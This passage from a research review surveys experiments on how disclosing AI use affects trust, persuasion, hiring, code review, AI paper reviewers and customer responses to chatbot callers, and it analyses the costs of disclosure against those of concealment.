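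Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that support for a policy rests on settled political attitudes that one article rarely shifts. This may be true of basic income, but it cannot account for the American result. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the American experiment, says the team deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm views, such as geoengineering and importing prescription drugs. Opinions on these topics moved by almost ten points, and the label still made no difference.

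A campaign group that wants to change minds therefore probably loses little by labelling an AI-written argument. A newspaper has more to lose, because it sells accurate, interesting articles, and the British label reduced both perceived accuracy and interest.

The penalty for disclosure may be larger for public health agencies, which need people to remember what they read. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing at the outset that AI had generated a health message made it less credible and led people to retain 17 percent less of the information. When the disclosure came only afterwards, the source lost substantial trust and seemed less transparent. Readers who saw no disclosure did not suspect AI in these professionally written messages. In the simple model of concealment, this means that the penalties for disclosure and exposure were both substantial,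 while readers' own suspicion added little to the chance of exposure.

### Labels on true and false posts

AI labels hurt true claims more than false ones in an experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication*, described in The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. This is the opposite of what should happen if labels make people read more carefully, as regulators hope. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight posts on food safety and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote four from accurate information and four from rumours that fact-checkers had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

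The AI label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones. According to The Debrief, the researchers attribute the rise to a "machine heuristic", the assumption that computers are objective, which makes anything that sounds like a bare fact more believable. People with negative views of AI distrusted labelled posts more, but the label still gave false posts some boost among them.

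A simpler possible explanation is that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pretest to pick true posts that people found quite believable and false posts that they found rather unbelievable, so less confident readers would rate both sets closer to the middle, producing the same pattern. Under either explanation, the label hurts honest publishers and helps publishers of rumours. The result comes from one country and one alarmingly worded label, so it is not a reliable guide to how a milder label would work elsewhere.

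### Images and the implied authenticity effect

Researchers have tested how labelling some images affects people's judgments of the unlabelled ones around them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 12 invented posts, most of them political, to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts contained real news photographs and six pictures that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another. After each post, participants said whether the event it showed had happened.

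The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Most of these pictures were deceptive, so a regulator would want this drop. But it would hurt a seller whose AI picture is accurate, because people apparently treated a neutral statement about how a picture was made as a warning about its truth. In an American experiment from December 2023 that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, "AI-generated" had about half the effect, while "Manipulated" matched the German figure.

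People who had seen labels also believed the unlabelled posts slightly more than the control group did, by 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations. This increase, called the implied authenticity effect, was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label.

The gain in belief per unlabelled post was only about a fifth of the loss per labelled post, but participants in the label groups each saw nine unlabelled posts and three labelled ones. Belief fell by a total of about 0.27 across the labelled posts and rose by a total of about 0.17 across the unlabelled ones, so the spillover offset more than half of the fall. If the spillover per post stayed the same in a feed where fewer than one post in six carried a label, the total gain would exceed the total loss. However, it might well shrink when labels are rarer, and the experiment did not test such a feed.

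The harm from the spillover depends on which pictures benefit. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, which is welcome. Belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be chance, but the study was too small to show that the two increases differ. If the true effect on unlabelled AI pictures is at the upper end of the range consistent with the data, someone who leaves an AI picture unlabelled would avoid the penalty and also gain a little credibility because other people label theirs.

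### Food, product pages and suspected fakes

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, describes work by Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and colleagues in the *British Food Journal*. People who saw food pictures labelled as AI-generated said they were less likely to buy the food. They also thought the pictures were less authentic and had taken less effort, and they expected the food to taste worse. The drop was larger when the food carried a higher price premium, so the restaurants that charge the most may have the strongest reason to omit the label. All three experiments used imagined scenarios and did not measure actual purchases.

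Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), which itself carries an AI-generated label, reports mixed results from a second product experiment, in which 276 people saw a product page for a power bank or a perfume. An "AI-generated" watermark lowered the perceived authenticity of the power-bank page by about half a point, which was barely statistically significant. The fall was not significant when both products were combined. A "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect, perhaps because people already assume that an unlabelled product photograph came from a camera. After the researchers adjusted for judgements such as perceived authenticity, the AI watermark was associated with a slightly higher intention to buy. As with the policy arguments, people may think less of a picture and still want to buy the product.

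The same article describes a test by Nielsen Norman Group that used no labels. Its researcher showed 77 American adults six versions of a fictional consulting firm's homepage for ten seconds each, three with AI pictures and three with stock photographs. Ratings of trust and professionalism did not differ reliably between the two kinds. But people who suspected that a picture came from AI rated the site lower, even when the picture was a real photograph. One participant dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated".

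The finding is only suggestive. Pipeline Mag notes that the group did not count how many people were suspicious and ran no significance test. It is also unclear whether suspicion lowers trust or the reverse, because people who dislike a website may be quicker to call its pictures fake. But if suspicion does lower trust, staying silent about AI use does not fully protect a seller, and a seller who used no AI can be penalized for a real photograph that looks very polished.

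### Effort, authenticity and accuracy

The three main explanations for the penalty are that readers think AI work took too little effort, is not authentic, or is likely to be wrong. Researchers usually test such an explanation with mediation analysis, in which they measure the suspected cause, adjust for it statistically, and see how much of the label's effect is left. *The authenticity penalty* found that, for creative writing, perceived authenticity accounted for −0.292 of a total effect of −0.327. The remaining −0.034 could be due to chance.

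Raj and colleagues randomly assigned only the label and measured authenticity by asking readers, so their results do not establish that a lower sense of authenticity caused the penalty. Readers who liked the story less because of the label might have called it less authentic for that reason. In some of the experiments, adjusting for perceived effort or for the reader's emotional response removed the penalty as well as adjusting for authenticity did. The argument for authenticity is that it accounted for the effect in every experiment that measured it.

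The case for effort has a similar weakness. When Todasco and Cesare asked readers of their two very short stories how long the writing had taken, the typical answer was 148 minutes under a human label, 75 with no label and 6 under an AI label. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. Yet ratings were not reliably lower under the AI label than under the human one. For one of the stories, the mediation analysis implies that the AI label lowered enjoyment by about one point through lower perceived effort and raised it by slightly more than one point through some unidentified route. It is more plausible that enjoyment partly drives the guesses, because people assume that a story they liked took longer to write. Among readers who saw the human label, the story that people enjoyed more also received the longer time estimates.

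Perceived effort may affect how people judge the writer more than how they judge the work. McGuire found in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* that ratings of work made with AI did not reliably differ, but people thought less of its creators and believed they had put in less effort.

The joint-authorship labels provide a better test, because the explanations predict different results for them. If readers were marking stories down for a lack of human labour, a person who wrote with AI's help should get partial credit. Raj and colleagues found no such credit. This fits better with the idea that readers stop seeing a story as somebody's own expression once AI is involved at all. The result is not conclusive, since readers may have assumed that the person did almost nothing.

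Doubts about accuracy cannot explain the penalty on fiction, such as stories about aliens. Doubts about AI's competence don't seem to explain it either, because articles praising AI's abilities left it unchanged. Doubts about accuracy remain a good explanation for the penalty on news, which a short, neutral introduction to the technology reduced. But a general belief that AI is unreliable would have lowered the credibility of the false Weibo posts as well as the true ones, so the Weibo results need a further explanation, such as the machine heuristic or a loss of confidence in one's own judgement.

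Some of the apparent agreement on authenticity comes from using the word to mean different things. In fiction it means roughly that the words come from a person. For the German Instagram users it meant that the pictured event had happened, and for a restaurant's customers it may mean that the plate will look like the photograph. A seller can address that last concern with evidence, for example by promising that every picture matches the dish, but a novelist can't make an equivalent promise about a chapter that AI drafted.

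To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary each one independently. Todasco and Cesare propose manipulating perceived effort directly for both human and AI work. A researcher could tell some readers that an AI story took ten seconds and others that its author spent three weeks directing and revising the AI's drafts. Comparing the two groups' ratings would show whether writers could reduce the penalty by describing their work in more detail than a bare label does.

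## Experiments on people who admit using AI at work

A manager's opinion of an AI-assisted report can differ from their opinion of the employee who submitted it. McGuire found this kind of difference for creative work. The manager's opinion of the employee may matter more to the employee, since it affects who gets promoted.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who did not. Those disclosing included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and investment funds. The tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements, according to *I Use AI at Work*, the researchers' summary for the Mexican business school EGADE. Legal analysts and hiring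 managers reacted much as students and the general public did.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. It also reports that investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. According to Glessmer (2025), who blogs about university teaching, the students had less trust in the professor who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant, so they were not objecting only to the professor handing off the grading.

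In this research, trust means a willingness to depend on someone whose actions you can't control. A later experiment by the same researchers, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), shows how they measure it. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the rest saw only a loading wheel. Participants then answered four questions about the director, such as whether they would be comfortable giving him a task that was critical to them if they couldn't monitor him.

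Average trust was 15 percent lower with the disclosure (2.38) than without it (2.81). That percentage depends on where the scale begins. If the lowest possible score was 1, the drop is 24 percent when measured from the bottom of the scale. The standardised effect was d = 0.46, about twice the average that Zehnle and colleagues found for responses to AI in general, but with 94 people the margin of error runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.87. A dismissal letter is also an unusually harsh test, because many people would find a machine-drafted dismissal callous even if they had no objection to a machine-drafted sales report.

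### The explanation from legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. People expect professors to grade and designers to design. When someone admits using AI, others see that she works differently and begin to wonder whether she is committed to the job and whether the work reflects her own judgement. Breaking these expectations loses her a lot of trust, while meeting them earns little because everybody assumes she will.

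One comparison in the 2025 paper supports this explanation over plain algorithm aversion. If people only doubted the AI's output, they should trust a person who uses AI at least as much as an AI working alone, since the person can catch mistakes. But Glessmer reports that they trusted the person less than the AI. An AI working alone does what people expect of it, while a person who uses AI seems to have left part of her job to something else.

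The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. In the warehouse experiment, a statistical model was consistent with the idea that disclosure first makes the director's methods seem unusual, which then lowers his perceived commitment and authenticity. But Schilke and Reimann randomly assigned only the disclosure, and they acknowledge that the design cannot establish the order of the steps. In a companion study, they asked 130 people about a human resources manager who screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Of these, 54 had no concerns. The other 76 explained their concerns under three headings, one of which the researchers had defined as the extent to which an activity is "common practice". That definition may have prompted the many answers that using ChatGPT was not common practice.

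Softer wording did not remove the penalty. Ober reports that trust still fell when people said AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed its output. Calling AI just a tool did not help either. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when the audience already knew AI was involved.

### Disclosure compared with exposure

In the experiments, trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude from this that being upfront may be the better policy.

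That conclusion depends on how likely exposure is. In the simple model of concealment, where disclosure causes a loss of D and exposure causes a loss of L, disclosing has the smaller expected loss when the chance of exposure is above D / L. This threshold is below 100 percent because L is larger than D, but we can't tell how far below from the ranking alone. Ober gives no figure for the loss from exposure, so the table shows results for several values, using the professor's 16 percent as the loss from disclosure.

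| Assumed loss of trust if exposed | Chance of exposure above which disclosing costs less |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 24% | 67% |
| 32% | 50% |
| 64% | 25% |

Even if exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, a professor who cared only about trust would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of being found out was above 50%. That chance is probably much lower for a single set of grades, so exposure would have to be several times as damaging as disclosure before disclosing became the better choice.

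Repeated AI use lowers the threshold because the risk of exposure adds up. Someone with a 5 percent chance of exposure on each of 20 independent assignments has a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If colleagues mark her down only once for being open about AI, and the penalty for exposure is twice as large, she would do better to disclose at the start. Suspicion also lowers the threshold, since people who stay silent may be marked down anyway. If the penalty for suspicion is S when nobody exposes her, the threshold becomes (D − S) / (L − S). With D at 16, L at 32 and S at 4, it falls from 50 to 43 percent.

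The calculation also counts only trust. An employee who breaks a disclosure rule can lose her job, and some people would disclose because they think it is right. An employer that wants honest disclosure can make exposure more likely or punish concealment more severely, and Schilke and Reimann suggest using AI detectors to enforce a compulsory rule. Glessmer calls the detectors "questionable". False positives would impose the largest loss of trust on some people who had nothing to disclose.

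### Laziness and competence

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 participants, on what people think of colleagues who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those assigned the AI tool expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about it.

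The second experiment showed that they were right to expect this. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Help from other sources did not have the same effect, so the penalty is not just for needing help. The employee's age, gender and occupation varied across 384 descriptions, but none of these made a difference.

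An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), suggests a reason. Good work is normally evidence of skill and effort because it is hard to produce without them. AI makes good work easier to produce, so a good report is weaker evidence of the skill and effort of the person who submitted it. On this view, even observers who trust AI completely could think less of people who use it.

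In the third experiment, each of 1,718 people played a hiring manager and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often tended to prefer daily users. This is indirect evidence about disclosure, because the managers were judging a habit rather than an admission about a particular piece of work. It does suggest that people act on these opinions when a mistake would lower their pay.

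In the fourth experiment, the penalty depended on the task. People who did not use AI thought its users were lazy and a poor fit for the job, especially when the work was manual, such as taking notes by hand. For sending personalised emails, a task that clearly suits AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited. This fits the finding of Castelo and colleagues that people accept algorithms for some tasks and resist them for others. It is harder to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's results, in which trust fell even for routine emails. But the two teams measured different things, and people can think someone is well suited to sending emails with AI and still trust her less when she says that AI wrote the one they are reading.

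### Reputation and denial

A strong reputation did not protect a composer from the penalty for disclosing AI use in experiments by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent (2026), described in SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026). Participants heard a short piece of video-game music credited either to the Oscar-winning composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student. For some, the credit added that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". Listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on the AI less than the student had, but the addition damaged both reputations.

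A second experiment was about an advertising employee known for creative work. In different versions, the employee disclosed using AI for the creative work, said that AI had helped only with administrative tasks, denied using AI, or did not mention it. Disclosing creative use lowered people's opinion of the employee's creativity and reputation. Denying AI use was no better for the employee than not mentioning it.

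The legitimacy account can explain the second result, because an employee who denies using AI is only confirming what people already assumed. Readers may also have found an unprompted denial odd. Either way, people who avoid AI get no reward for saying so, at least while audiences assume that unlabelled work is human. If most people came to assume that such work involved AI, a believable denial might become valuable.

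### Where the penalty disappears

Programmers provide the best evidence that the penalty is not universal. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code and told them that another engineer had written it either with or without AI assistance. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) gives the figures. Reviewers rated the author's competence at 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it, a fall of 9 percent (d = −0.31). Ratings of the code itself fell only from 7.02 to 6.90, which could be chance. The competence penalty was twice as large for women, at 0.83 points against 0.41 for men.

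Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They lowered the competence ratings they gave by 0.90 points, or 0.46 standard deviations. Among adopters, the difference was only 0.02 standard deviations.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, looked for the penalty among 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. A note with each piece said either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used, and the supposed author was either a beginner or a principal engineer. The researchers assigned the notes and authors at random.

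The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.034 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). It also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, perceived laziness or willingness to recommend the author for a job. Seniority did affect competence ratings, which were 0.178 higher for identical code when the author was a principal engineer.

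The interval rules out a penalty as large as the one among the 1,026 engineers, which Butler and colleagues convert to about −0.28 on their scale, but not one a little under half that size. Ruling out the larger penalty also depends on people having read the note, which was one sentence in a short description of the code. The researchers did not check whether each participant had seen it. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the note said AI had helped, compared with 7 of 236 otherwise, so some people certainly noticed. But if only half did, the interval for those who noticed would stretch to about −0.26, and if fewer than 46 percent did, it would include the earlier penalty.

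The seniority result is only partly reassuring on this point. It shows that what the engineers knew about an author could influence them, but the author's title stayed at the top of the page and participants answered a question about it after every review. Each participant also saw two notes admitting AI use and two denying it, which may have revealed the purpose of the study. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may be reluctant to rate a colleague lower for using one in a study run by their employer. Even so, a large penalty among these engineers is unlikely.

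### Whether familiarity removes the penalty

The programming studies suggest that the penalty will fade as AI use spreads. According to Butler and colleagues, 41 percent of the reviewers in the earlier experiment had adopted AI. Weighting the reactions of non-adopters (−0.46) and adopters (−0.02) by their shares gives an average of about −0.28, close to the −0.31 for all reviewers together. If 98 percent were adopters, the average would be about −0.03. The Microsoft result is about what one would predict if nearly everyone has adopted AI and adopters never penalise its use.

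This prediction assumes that adopting AI changes people's opinion of others who use it. The causation could run the other way, because engineers who look down on AI users are presumably slower to start using AI themselves. If they start only because their employer insists, they may keep their low opinion of AI users, and the penalty will persist. None of these experiments assigned people to use AI for a few months and then measured how they judged others.

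EGADE reports that neither general familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. A favourable attitude to technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it. People who used AI themselves still penalised others for using it, which the researchers call a form of hypocrisy.

A 2026 experiment by the software company Atlassian had a similar result. In *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 American office workers judged the same email summary from a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project when a note disclosed AI use than when the note did not mention AI. In a separate survey a few weeks later, 94 percent of American office workers said they used AI at work. The 6 percent who did not could not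 have produced a 24-point drop even if all of them had refused to recommend the colleague, so many people who use AI must have penalised the colleague for disclosing it.

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who are probably more used to AI, so familiarity with chatbots may make people less comfortable with a doctor who consults one.

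Whether AI is an accepted way to do the job seems to matter more. Atlassian found that the judgement of laziness almost vanished among workers who said their own teams celebrated AI use. The comparison was not randomised, so it may partly reflect AI enthusiasts being quicker to describe their teams as enthusiastic, and Atlassian sells workplace software. But a difference in acceptance would explain why heavy AI users at Microsoft do not penalise AI-assisted code while heavy users elsewhere penalise AI-assisted emails. Programmers at Microsoft take AI help for granted, whereas many office workers use AI without being sure that they are supposed to.

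The legitimacy account also predicts this. Schilke and Reimann argue that once AI use becomes routine, admitting it may no longer seem unusual enough to make people question someone's commitment and sincerity. On this view, the penalty should disappear at different times in different jobs, and it may last longest where people pay for personal attention, as with a doctor. The dates of the studies fit neither a steady decline nor a permanent penalty. Microsoft's engineers showed no measurable penalty in autumn 2025, but Atlassian's office workers showed a large one the following spring. Repeating one experiment in the same workplaces every year would be a better test than comparing different experiments on different tasks.

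Employees can reduce the penalty somewhat by how they explain their use of AI. Atlassian's participants were more willing to recommend a colleague who said AI had helped her support the team and the client (51 percent) than one who said it had saved her time (43 percent). They were less willing to recommend either of them than a colleague who said nothing.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems now read some of these admissions. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on how the authors used AI, and AI models increasingly help to review papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) took 150 of these submissions and changed only that section, using up to nine statements per paper that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI systems, including models from Anthropic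 and Google, wrote 23,652 reviews of the resulting versions.

Statements that AI had polished the writing, written code or given feedback on the research did not reliably change any system's ratings, and the confidence intervals exclude a loss of more than 0.21 points on the ten-point scale. When the statement said that AI had done all the work, every system lowered its rating, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. Three of the six also gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. The exact wording may also matter, because the statement crediting AI with all the work was the only one admitting AI use that did not add that the authors took responsibility for the content.

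A small penalty can still get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 percent of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. They added a disclosure of an AI agent's work to one accepted paper at a time, while the others reported no AI use. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even without the disclosure, because the AI reviewers are not fully consistent. For the three systems that penalised disclosure, disclosing raised the share rejected by a further 8 to 18 percentage points. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had lowered its ratings by only 0.19 points on average. Papers near the cut-off often have equal or nearly equal ratings, so a slight drop can push one below the others.

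Authors therefore have a reason to describe an agent's work as "assistance". Of the 160 disclosure statements from real submissions that the researchers read, 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own, and most of those still presented it as help. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider withholding it from the AI reviewer.

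## Field experiments on automated callers and customer service

In the workplace experiments, employees and authors had finished their work before anyone judged it. When an AI agent phones a customer, any disclosure comes while the customer can still hang up. Field experiments on such calls have found results ranging from an 80 percent fall in sales to no detectable loss.

### Sales calls in 2019

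The 80 percent figure comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*. The study randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. Some of the human callers were proficient and others inexperienced. The study also randomized when, if ever, customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists the options as never, at the start of the conversation, after the conversation, and after a purchase.

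The calls were highly structured, so the chatbot said much the same things whether or not it disclosed that it was a chatbot. The baseline was a chatbot that did not disclose this.

Luo and colleagues found that the undisclosed chatbot was as effective as the proficient workers and four times as effective as the inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of the call cut its purchase rate by 79.7 percent. So if the undisclosed chatbot made 100 sales, proficient workers would make about 100 from the same number of calls, inexperienced workers about 25, and the chatbot that disclosed at the start about 20.

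Disclosure apparently reduced purchases even among customers who stayed on the line to hear the offer. It made the calls much shorter, but the fall in purchases held up in checks for hang-ups and for customers who never responded. Excluding the people who hung up makes the groups less comparable, but those who stay after learning that the caller is a machine are probably more tolerant or more interested, which would make the penalty look too small.

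Customers thought the same chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they were told it was a chatbot. Luo said in the press release that they were also "curt" with it. Disclosure may therefore have changed the service as well as customers' opinion of it, since customers who cut a call short hear less of the offer.

The penalty for disclosure was smaller when the chatbot disclosed late. It was also smaller among customers who had used AI before. The 80 percent fall is for disclosure before the conversation, but the press release applies it to any customer who learns about the chatbot before purchasing. Disclosure after a purchase can't reduce that purchase, because when those customers decided, they knew no more than customers who were never told.

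A chatbot that discloses only at the end of the call could damage customers' later trust in the company, which purchase rates don't measure. In the experiment on health messages, the source lost substantial trust when the disclosure came only afterwards. A lender that wants to sell the same person another loan next year therefore has reason to worry about late disclosure, even if it looks better for sales.

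### What the 2019 result says about current agents

Luo and colleagues showed that disclosure alone can destroy most of a competent automated caller's commercial value, but their figure is a poor guide to the size of the penalty today. According to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Luo's chatbot offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal, and the experiment measured a single response within one minute. Customers who heard the disclosure first had very little time to find out that the chatbot was competent.

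A current AI agent can answer unexpected questions and hold a long conversation, so it has more opportunity to overcome a bad first impression. Customers also have far more experience with AI, one of the factors that reduced the penalty in 2019. Both differences suggest a smaller penalty now, but nobody can estimate how much smaller from the 2019 data. The experiment is even less informative about people who contact a company for help and find an AI answering, because the loan customers had not asked anyone to call.

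### Truck drivers and a chatbot that hesitates

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a similar test with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice chatbot called each driver, asked whether they still drove a particular route, and offered a load on it. The chatbot could not negotiate, and told drivers who asked about the price that someone would discuss it with them later.

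The paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, but the experiment ended before 14 December 2022. Xu and colleagues' online appendix analyses calls that the platform made after adopting the paper's recommendations, and those calls run only to that date. The experiment's chatbot therefore predates the widespread use of voice agents built on large language models.

The chatbot introduced itself to some drivers as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics". In the sample transcript, it then immediately called itself the dispatcher, as the undisclosed version did, so the disclosure was fairly weak. Xu and colleagues also made some versions sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "um". The percentages below are based on the regression estimates in the appendix, which adjust for features of the driver's truck and the load.

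| Version of the chatbot | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, no disclosure | 85% | 35% |
| Plain speech, disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Human-like speech, no disclosure | 92% | 49% |
| Human-like speech, disclosure | 87% | 50% |

With plain speech, disclosure lowered the response rate from 85.0 to 73.9 percent, the result that summaries of the paper usually lead with. But the share of all drivers willing to take the load did not fall; it was 35.4 percent without disclosure and 36.2 percent with it. Among the drivers who responded, willingness was about 42 percent without disclosure and 49 percent with it. Most of the drivers who dropped out on hearing the disclosure would probably have turned down the load anyway.

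This 11 percent is not comparable to the 79.7 percent from 2019, because the first counts responses and the second counts purchases. The closest measure to a purchase in the freight experiment is willingness to take a load. The margin of error for the effect of disclosure on that measure runs from a loss of about 2.4 percentage points to a gain of about 4.1. This range includes a loss of a few acceptances per hundred calls but excludes a loss of four in five acceptances. Some of the willing drivers may still have dropped out when a person called to agree the price.

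UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that companies can be honest about their chatbots and still perform well if the chatbots talk more like people. The figures partly support this. A disclosed chatbot with human-like speech got about as many responses as an undisclosed one with plain speech, and many more acceptances.

But a company can use human-like speech whether or not it discloses, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison for concealment. Between them, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points (with a margin of error, roughly 3.5 to 7.5), and again there was no detectable drop in acceptances. Human-like speech roughly halved the penalty and improved the chatbot's results enough to offset the rest. The penalty may have shrunk partly because some drivers did not take in the words "AI customer service"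 when a hesitant, human-sounding voice spoke them.

YunYou adopted the new speaking style. Among 572 drivers whom the chatbot called both before and after the change, responses rose by about 7 points and willingness by about 12. This comparison has no control group, so other changes on the fast-growing platform may explain some of both increases.

Making an AI representative sound human can also lower customer satisfaction. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), people imagined asking an AI representative for help with an order or a website. When the representative first made small talk about the flu season, they found the exchange awkward and were less satisfied. Small talk about an illness the AI cannot catch draws more attention to the pretence of being human than an "um", which people barely notice.

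### Debt collection and job interviews

Two larger field experiments used an AI that people knew or could easily tell was an AI. Neither had a group that dealt with a concealed AI, so they compare only two of the table's four cells. They still show how much business an openly artificial caller can do.

Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese consumer lender whose automated callers used a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily tell was not human. For a random sample of overdue loans, the company had the AI call half of the borrowers for the first few days and people call the other half. In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a person. But those called by the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay the same day.

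The AI's limited ability explains some of this. It sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories, and its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. The fact that the caller was a machine may also have contributed. Borrowers were less likely to keep a promise they had made to the AI, and Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe moral duties to a machine, an idea with some support from experiments on trust and cooperation. Human callers took over every case on the sixth day, but a year later the borrowers who had first heard from the AI had repaid about 1 percent less of the overdue amount.

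In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found nearly the opposite in job interviews. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, called Anna AI, disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made the hiring decisions, and the applicants knew this.

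The AI's interviews led to job offers for 9.73 percent of applicants, compared with 8.70 percent for human interviews, an increase of 12 percent. The company's recruiters had predicted a decrease. Applicants interviewed by the AI accepted offers at a similar rate and were about as likely to recommend the company, though they found the conversation less natural. Of these applicants, 3.30 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by humans. Jabarian and Henkel report in the revised paper (2026) that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

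In the AI group, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI. (Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, an account from Jabarian's university, gives 3.2 percent.) This share is the experiment's closest measure of a disclosure penalty. The disclosure itself may have driven away fewer applicants, since some of them would surely have noticed without it that they were talking to a machine. But others may have left for the same reason without saying so. The 12 percent gain in offers already accounts for everyone who left, because it compares all applicants in the two groups.

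When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI, so telling them about it in advance did not deter most of them. Those who picked it had lower average scores on language and analytical tests, possibly because weaker applicants hoped an AI would be easier to face.

### Complaints and support chats

Customers who contact a company themselves want something from it, and the evidence on them is weaker. *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) reports figures from Answering Service Care showing that callers abandon about 4 percent of calls when a person answers and nearly 25 percent when a disclosed AI does. The company sells human call answering, and the figures don't come from an experiment. They also compare a disclosed AI with a person, not with the same AI undisclosed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of disclosure itself.

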